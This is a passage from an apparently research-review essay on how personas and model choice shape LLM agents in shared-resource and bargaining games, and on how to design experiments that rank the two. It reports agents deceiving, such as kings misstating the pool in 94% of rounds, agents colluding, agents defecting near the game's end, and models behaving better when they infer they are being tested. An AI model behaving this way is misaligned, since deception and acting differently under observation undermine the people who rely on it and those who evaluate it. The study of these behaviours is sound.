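The paper shows survival times for each population and model only in charts, so the full experiment does not allow an exact comparison between the effects of motive and model. A smaller test on three models allows a rough comparison. In that test, agents could vote on a policy but could not learn from one another's results. Selfish groups lasted 38.2 rounds and the average for all groups was 27.1, which implies about 21.5 for the altruistic and mixed groups together. GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two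 models. Selfish groups therefore lasted about 17 rounds longer than the other populations, and GPT-4o groups lasted about 16 rounds less than the other models' groups. Each gap compares an extreme group with the rest, so the results show only that motive can matter about as much as model under some rules.

The persona's 2% share in the main experiment may also be low because agents replaced the sentence stating their motive. They were invited every round to rewrite their strategy based on what they had seen. Repeating the motive in a system message each round would be a stronger test.

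### Friendly and hostile groups

Agents can also be told how they regard one another. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added such descriptions to GovSim's fishery and ran it on four models, with three or five agents. Each description covered one of three relationships: attitude (how warmly agents regard each other), trust (how far they believe each other) or influence (how they respond to each other's proposals). Scores ranged from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Each agent saw everybody's scores and was told to consider them in every decision.

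The researchers combined their measures into a score out of 100. Survival time, survival rate and over-usage are worth 25 points each, and total catch and equality are worth 12.5 each. The table gives the score in all-positive groups minus the score in all-negative ones, for three agents.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81 | +81 | +82 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +68 | +39 | +78 |
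| Llama-3.3-70B | +37 | +37 | +38 |
| Qwen3-32B | +25 | +50 | −21 |

Ten of the twelve differences are clearly above zero. The exceptions are Qwen's results for attitude and influence, which could be noise because each condition had only five runs.

The paper doesn't report changes in survival and over-usage separately for each relationship. Given the weights, though, improvements in over-usage, catch and equality could add at most 50 points combined, so at least 30 of GPT-4.1's 81 points must come from longer or more frequent survival.

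These are among the largest effects of prompt wording on a shared resource, but they come from comparing friendship with hostility rather than with the usual prompt. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 agents with positive relationships scored about the same as agents with no relationships described, so hostility seems to lower this model's scores more than friendliness raises them. Llama agents gained from positive relationships in several setups, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen agents gained in some and lost in others.

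In groups of three, even telling agents that they felt neutral toward one another lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons with the prompt that didn't mention relationships. Perhaps agents told to consider their relationships pay less attention to the lake, but the experiment didn't test this.

### The power of a king and the title

An agent's role can include a right to take more than the others. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) compared four games in which four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. The money left after each round doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left.

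An agent gets 33 cents for each dollar it takes from the pool, while all four agents get 25 cents each for every dollar left there. Taking a dollar therefore earns an agent 8 cents more than leaving it, and costs each of the other three 25 cents.

In the equal game, all four agents choose at the same time and can take at most $30 each. In the boss game, one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. A king also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In the fourth game, the king also tells the others how large the pool is and may lie about it. Borah tested eleven models. The average survival times for the six in the main comparison, in rounds, were:

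| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | 11.5 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The game accounts for 51% of the variation between these 24 averages, the model for 33% and the interaction between game and model for 16%. Removing the $30 limit reduced survival the most, by an average of 3.7 rounds between the boss and king games. The chance to lie made no detectable further difference to survival, although the kings misstated the pool in 94% of rounds.

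This 51% is an effect of power, not of persona. To test whether the titles mattered, Borah reran the king game on two models, replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels such as "Agent D" and "Agent A" but keeping the powers the same. The results barely changed. GPT-4o groups still lasted 12 rounds in every run, and their leaders took 30.0% of what the others left, compared with 29.7% for kings. GPT-4o-mini groups still collapsed after about one round, and their leaders took 98%, compared with 96% for kings.

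The amounts the leaders took are better evidence than the survival times, because the two models were already at opposite extremes and survival could hardly rise for one or fall for the other. A model in the middle, such as o3, would have been a more sensitive test. The experiment also used only the title "king", so it doesn't show that a king's character is irrelevant. Describing a ruler who protects the peasants, or despises them, might have a much larger effect.

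GPT-4o's perfect survival record depends partly on the game ending after round 12. In the runs Borah examined, its king took about $15 in round 11 and about $75 in round 12, reasoning that sustainability no longer mattered in the final month. A king that would have held back indefinitely would have the same survival time of 12 rounds. The paper's comparison with people can't be used as printed, because it lists human kings as taking an average of $18.16 when the peasants had left only $13.41.

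### Occupation and temperament

None of these five studies gave agents Big Five traits. Borah left out personality and occupation to keep stereotypes from affecting the results. The altruists in Gupta and colleagues' study come closest to agreeable agents, but their personas were instructions about fishing rather than descriptions of temperament.

Piatti and colleagues did vary the agents' occupation in the two other versions of GovSim, where the agents are shepherds who share a pasture or factory owners who pollute a river. The stock regrows the same way in all three versions, yet agents did better as fishers. The researchers suggest that fishing is simpler because agents only have to track the fish, whereas a shepherd has to think about both sheep and grass. The story changed along with the job, so the difference can't be attributed to the occupation.

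The story agents are given can change how they treat a shared resource. Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a shared house where agents had to remove trash, and kept the mathematics the same. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents had emptied the lake in the first month, but they kept the house livable for all 12 months. Some agents proposed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. To isolate the effect of occupation, an experimenter could keep the lake and make the villagers accountants, soldiers or marine biologists, though a biologist persona might help simply by reminding the agent how fish reproduce.

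## Whether the published comparisons can rank persona against model

An experiment can rank persona against model only if it varies both on the same task, and the experiments that do this disagree. The persona had the larger effect on a surgical chair's decisions and on fair offers in the ultimatum game, while the model had the larger effect on rejected offers and on comments in simulated social networks. Some of this disagreement may be real, since the tasks differ, but some probably comes from how researchers chose their personas, models and measures.

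### The choice of personas and models

Variance depends on squared distances, so doubling the gap between two personas quadruples the variance due to persona without changing the variance due to model. Bai and colleagues compared an autocratic chair with an avoidant one on two models that behaved much alike, which favored finding a larger effect for persona. Roytburg and Ippolito used ordinary biographies on five models with distinctive writing styles, which favored the model effect instead. As in the invented two-by-two example, replacing one model can reverse the ranking.

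It is defensible to test either extreme or ordinary personas. Extreme personas are the right test of how much harm an edited prompt could do. Roytburg and Ippolito could defend their choice by saying that they took their personas from accounts on a real platform and didn't write them to produce an effect. But a test of what a persona can do is no substitute for a test of what personas usually do, or vice versa.

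It helps if researchers say what range of personas they meant to cover, because readers can then at least judge whether those personas are extreme. Bin Tareaf set the average of each personality trait at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, varied how much individual agents differed from that average, and included one condition calibrated to people. The models were not chosen to cover a range in this way, since the experiment used one main model and repeated the key conditions on a second.

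### What the persona is compared with

"The effect of adding a persona" can mean three different things, depending on whether the baseline is a bare prompt, a neutral persona or a role label. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents label transcripts of math tutoring. Their neutral agents were "balanced and reflective", which is itself a personality.

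Agents have a character even without an assigned persona. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, found that models tended to come across as happy, conscientious, agreeable and open unless they were assigned a persona with different traits. A hostile persona is therefore further from the default than a kind one, and its effect will tend to look larger for that reason alone.

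Manoranjan and Gaikwad kept the role labels in their no-persona condition to preserve the structure of the game. That is a fair reason, and their seven persona versions gave them a way to measure what the labels did. One version said only "You are the [role] agent in this game". Another made the industrialist a profit-maximizing executive who saw regulation as a threat, and a third told agents to maximize their payoffs and use the persona only for style. Separate results for these versions would have helped to distinguish the effects of a label, a character and an instruction, but the main results instead give the number of different outcomes across all seven.

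*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* recommends that researchers publish the exact persona text, remove its parts one at a time, and try other wordings on several models. In its own simulations, removing the private persona changed the group's behavior, but removing the public biography that other agents could read did not. The neutral rewrite of the disagreeable adjectives is another such test.

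### Five runs per condition

Many of these experiments ran each condition five times. If agents collude in two of five runs, the observed rate is 40%, but the 95% interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data) is about 12% to 77%. The table uses Wilson's method, which works fairly well for small samples.

| Runs per condition | Interval if 40% collude | Interval if none collude |
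|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% to 77% | 0% to 43% |
| 10 | 17% to 69% | 0% to 28% |
| 50 | 28% to 54% | 0% to 7% |
| 100 | 31% to 50% | 0% to 4% |

An experimenter would need nearly 100 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 40% to 60%. Detecting an interaction of the same size, where a persona's effect is 20 percentage points larger in one model than in another, takes about twice as many runs per condition. Small experiments are therefore least able to detect the interaction that the third view depends on.

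Small samples can still reveal large effects. If agents collude in all five runs with one persona and in none of five runs with another, a split that complete would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also had more than five runs, because they repeated each of 12 tragedy scenarios five times and pooled the results. For Qwen-32B's 90% rate, 60 independent runs would give an interval of 80% to 95%. But they used a temperature of 0.2, so repeated runs of one scenario may be nearly identical. If the repeats added no information, the interval would be roughly 63% to 98%. Either way, the rate is far from the zero they found with personas, so sample size is not a serious objection to their headline result, though it is a better objection to claims about modest differences between models.

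### Agents in the same run

Agents that talk, trade or fish together affect one another. One early defection can make a whole group distrustful, so counting ten defectors as ten independent observations makes a study's results look far more certain than they are. If a group shares a persona and a model, the number of independent observations is closer to the number of runs than to the number of agents.

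A standard formula estimates how much information the agents provide:

effective number = number of agents / (1 + (agents per run − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how similarly agents in the same run behave, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical behavior. In Roytburg and Ippolito's two-way networks, differences between runs explained 35% of the variation in comments per post, or about 30% after a correction for chance. Five runs of ten agents give as much information as 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 14, independent agents if ρ is 0.3, and as much as five if ρ is 1.

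Their own comparison is less exposed to this problem because different models competed within each run, so a lively or quiet run affected all of them. They also counted whole runs, and agents on every other model favored gpt-oss posts in 86 of the 94 two- and three-way runs that included gpt-oss. That count is better evidence than the variance shares, which treat each agent in each run as a separate record even though agents often compete for the same comments. The runs weren't fully independent either, because the two-way networks used five random starting points and the three-way networks used three.

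### Outcomes near zero or 100%

If one model's collusion rate starts near 0% or 100% and another's starts in the middle, a persona that influences both models equally can still change their rates by different amounts, which can look like an interaction between persona and model.

Suppose a ruthless persona multiplies the odds of collusion (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 7.4 in two models. A model with a 50% chance of colluding rises to 88%, and one with a 90% chance rises to 98.5%. The increases differ by about 30 percentage points, although the odds rise by the same factor. Whether persona and model interact therefore depends partly on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or in odds.

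A floor can be informative. A model that accepts every unfair offer under five different personas is hard to provoke, at least with those personas. But a group's rate of zero can hide changes in its members' behavior. In the environmental game, Llama and Mistral groups with personas never ended in tragedy, yet their agents chose the green option only 20–30% of the time. If only one agent in each group, plausibly the activist, chose the green option, the rate would be 25% and every tragedy would still be prevented.

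Manoranjan and Gaikwad also report that green choices fell to nearly zero in all four models when agents had no personas and saw the payoffs. If so, the personas did affect Llama and Mistral, and the group score didn't show it. But nearly zero green choices should have produced a tragedy in almost every run, and these two models produced none. The two results can't both be right if they describe the same runs, so it is unclear whether the personas affected Llama and Mistral.

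### Small and superseded models

The environmental game and the main ultimatum experiment used only small models. A small model may fail to follow a persona, misread a payoff table, or default to one answer. Any of these failures would change the measured effect of persona relative to that of model.

Using such models makes it easier for others to rerun an experiment, because researchers can download them and fix the exact version, whereas a company can change or withdraw a commercial model. Manoranjan and Gaikwad also argue that a pattern found in four models is unlikely to be a quirk of one. That argument supports their finding that groups with personas rarely ended in tragedy, but not the 90-point effect, which appeared only in the Qwen family.

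Some related results extend to 2026 models. Zeng and Rudzicz's finding about neutral wording held for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Bai and colleagues used 2026 models from the start. Fish and colleagues' pricing result held for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. Of these, only the surgical experiment compared personalities.

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) tested personas on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the agents played customers of home and car assistants, and the researchers measured how well the assistant met each customer's preferences. In two home tasks, customers who put comfort first were better served than those who wanted devices to run for less time, whichever model played them. In another task, which involved a breakfast stop, the persona's effect depended on the model.

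This is limited evidence that persona effects can keep their direction across current models. The researchers selected which contrasts to repeat, and parts of the setup changed along with the model, so the results can't show how much of any difference came from the model. The tasks also gave agents no reason to collude, deceive or punish.

### Whether agents play the persona or recognize the test

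All these comparisons assume that an agent keeps its persona when the task changes. Reusens and colleagues tested this on five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They assigned a mood, an occupation, a personality or a political stance, then had the models fill in questionnaires, write essays and social media posts, answer single questions, and hold short conversations. They scored the questionnaires with the standard keys and used GPT-4o to judge which traits the other responses expressed.

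Entropy measures how inconsistently a model expresses a trait. It is 0 if the model always expresses the same trait and 1 if its answers are evenly split. For Llama-3.3-70B, entropy was 0.07 for happy or sad personas, 0.23 for occupations, 0.27 for personalities and 0.40 for political stances. In single answers and conversations, the models expressed assigned traits no more consistently than unassigned ones.

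That comparison is weaker evidence against personas than it seems, because an unassigned trait can be very consistent when the model always falls back on the same cheerful, agreeable default. The questions also covered subjects such as music and television, which offer little chance to express a political persona. The result still shows that a persona visible in a questionnaire may be hard to detect in conversation, which is a problem for researchers who check personas only with questionnaires.

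Antagonistic and careless personas were among the hardest to sustain, and antagonism is the trait most relevant to misconduct. A weak effect in a long negotiation could mean that the persona doesn't matter or that the agent has stopped playing it. By contrast, Sakai and colleagues' disagreeable agents on GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, but their prompt came close to an order to defect. Agents may follow a persona more reliably the more it works like an instruction.

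Assigned occupations also came with personality traits. In the Qwen model that Reusens and colleagues examined most closely, every occupation except the economist came across as extroverted. An experimenter who compares an economist with a salesperson is probably changing temperament as well as job.

An agent may also respond to the experiment rather than to the persona. Training data presumably includes many accounts of how people play prisoner's dilemmas, ultimatum games and public goods games, so an agent told that it is disagreeable might infer what a disagreeable subject is supposed to do. It might also behave well because it infers that it is being tested. Reusens and colleagues cite Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that models gave more socially desirable answers to a personality questionnaire when they inferred that someone was evaluating them.

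An experimenter could separate these explanations by running every persona in four versions of a game. Two would name the experiment and two would present it as routine work. In each pair, one version would use the textbook story and the other an unfamiliar story with the same payoffs. If an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, it is probably a response to the name. If it disappears when the story changes, it may come from memory of the textbook case.

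However, disguising a game with a new story can itself change behavior, as it did when Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a shared house. Experimenters therefore need to try several stories, or they may mistake the effect of one story for the effect of recognizing the game.

### A design that could rank persona and model

In a better experiment, the experimenter would draw personas at random from a list of those developers actually give their agents, and models at random from a list of those companies actually use. The experimenter would then run every selected persona on every selected model in several scenarios. Within a run, all the agents would share one model and one persona. Groups that mix models or personas would need a separate experiment, because an agent's result would also depend on which models and personas the other agents had.

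Studies could add the bare prompt, the neutral persona and the role label as separate conditions, so that nobody has to decide in advance which one counts as "no persona". Bin Tareaf gave every persona configuration a 120-item personality questionnaire three times before the main runs. That is a useful check that the persona registers, but studies should also check behavior, since a model may not act the way it describes itself.

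The analysis would use a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much the outcome varies across a sampled set, such as the personas. Borchers and colleagues used one to predict whether two agents would immediately agree on a label. Their regression included whether the agents' personalities matched, the temperature, and the interaction between matching and temperature. It also adjusted for each piece of text, because some were harder to label.

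Mismatched personalities cut the odds of immediate agreement by 20% to 46% in four of six models and had no significant effect in the other two. But the researchers fitted a separate regression to each model. A significant effect in one model and a nonsignificant effect in another don't establish that the two effects differ. For that, the analysis needs all the models in one equation:

log-odds of the outcome = average + persona + model + (persona × model) + scenario + run

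The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. Using it keeps predicted rates between 0% and 100%, and makes the two jumps in the earlier example, from 50% to 88% and from 90% to 98.5%, the same size.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Average | The log-odds for a typical persona, model, scenario and run |
| Persona | How far one persona raises or lowers the outcome, averaged over models |
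| Model | How far one model raises or lowers it, averaged over personas |
| Persona × model | How far a particular pair departs from the sum of its persona and model effects |
| Scenario | How far one story or set of payoffs raises or lowers the outcome for everyone |
| Run | What the agents in one run share because they influenced one another |

Every term except the average has a variance, and comparing the persona variance with the model variance gives the ranking. If the outcome is a single yes or no for the whole group, such as whether a fishery collapsed, the analysis has to drop the run term, because the run's effect can't be distinguished from chance with only one result per run. A fuller version would add persona × scenario and model × scenario terms, since the same persona can affect offers and rejections very differently.

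Hu and Collier's 2024 study of how people rated texts is a precedent for the scenario term because it treated each text as a source of variation. In one set of toxicity ratings, the persona variables explained 4.5% of the variation and the texts explained about 57%. This shows that the material can matter more than the person, although the study measured human judgments rather than agents' actions.

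The number of models limits the precision of this design more than the number of runs does. Even if an experimenter knew the average collusion rate of each of five models exactly, the 95% interval for the variance between models would run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, assuming model effects are normally distributed. With 20 models, it would run from 0.58 to 2.1 times the estimate. The same limits apply to estimates of the variance between personas. Ferraz and colleagues used 17 models, which is a good number, but only five levels of one dark trait. Manoranjan and Gaikwad used four models, two of them from one family.

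With 20 personas, 20 models, ten scenarios and five runs of each combination, the experiment would need 20,000 runs. That is about 20 times the 991 in Bin Tareaf's study, but each run could be a short game. Five runs per combination would be enough because every persona and every model would appear in 1,000 runs.

The experimenter should report an interval for the difference between the persona and model variances. If the interval includes zero, the experiment hasn't ranked them. If the interaction variance is larger than both, a ranking of the averages would poorly predict how a given persona changes a given model's behavior.
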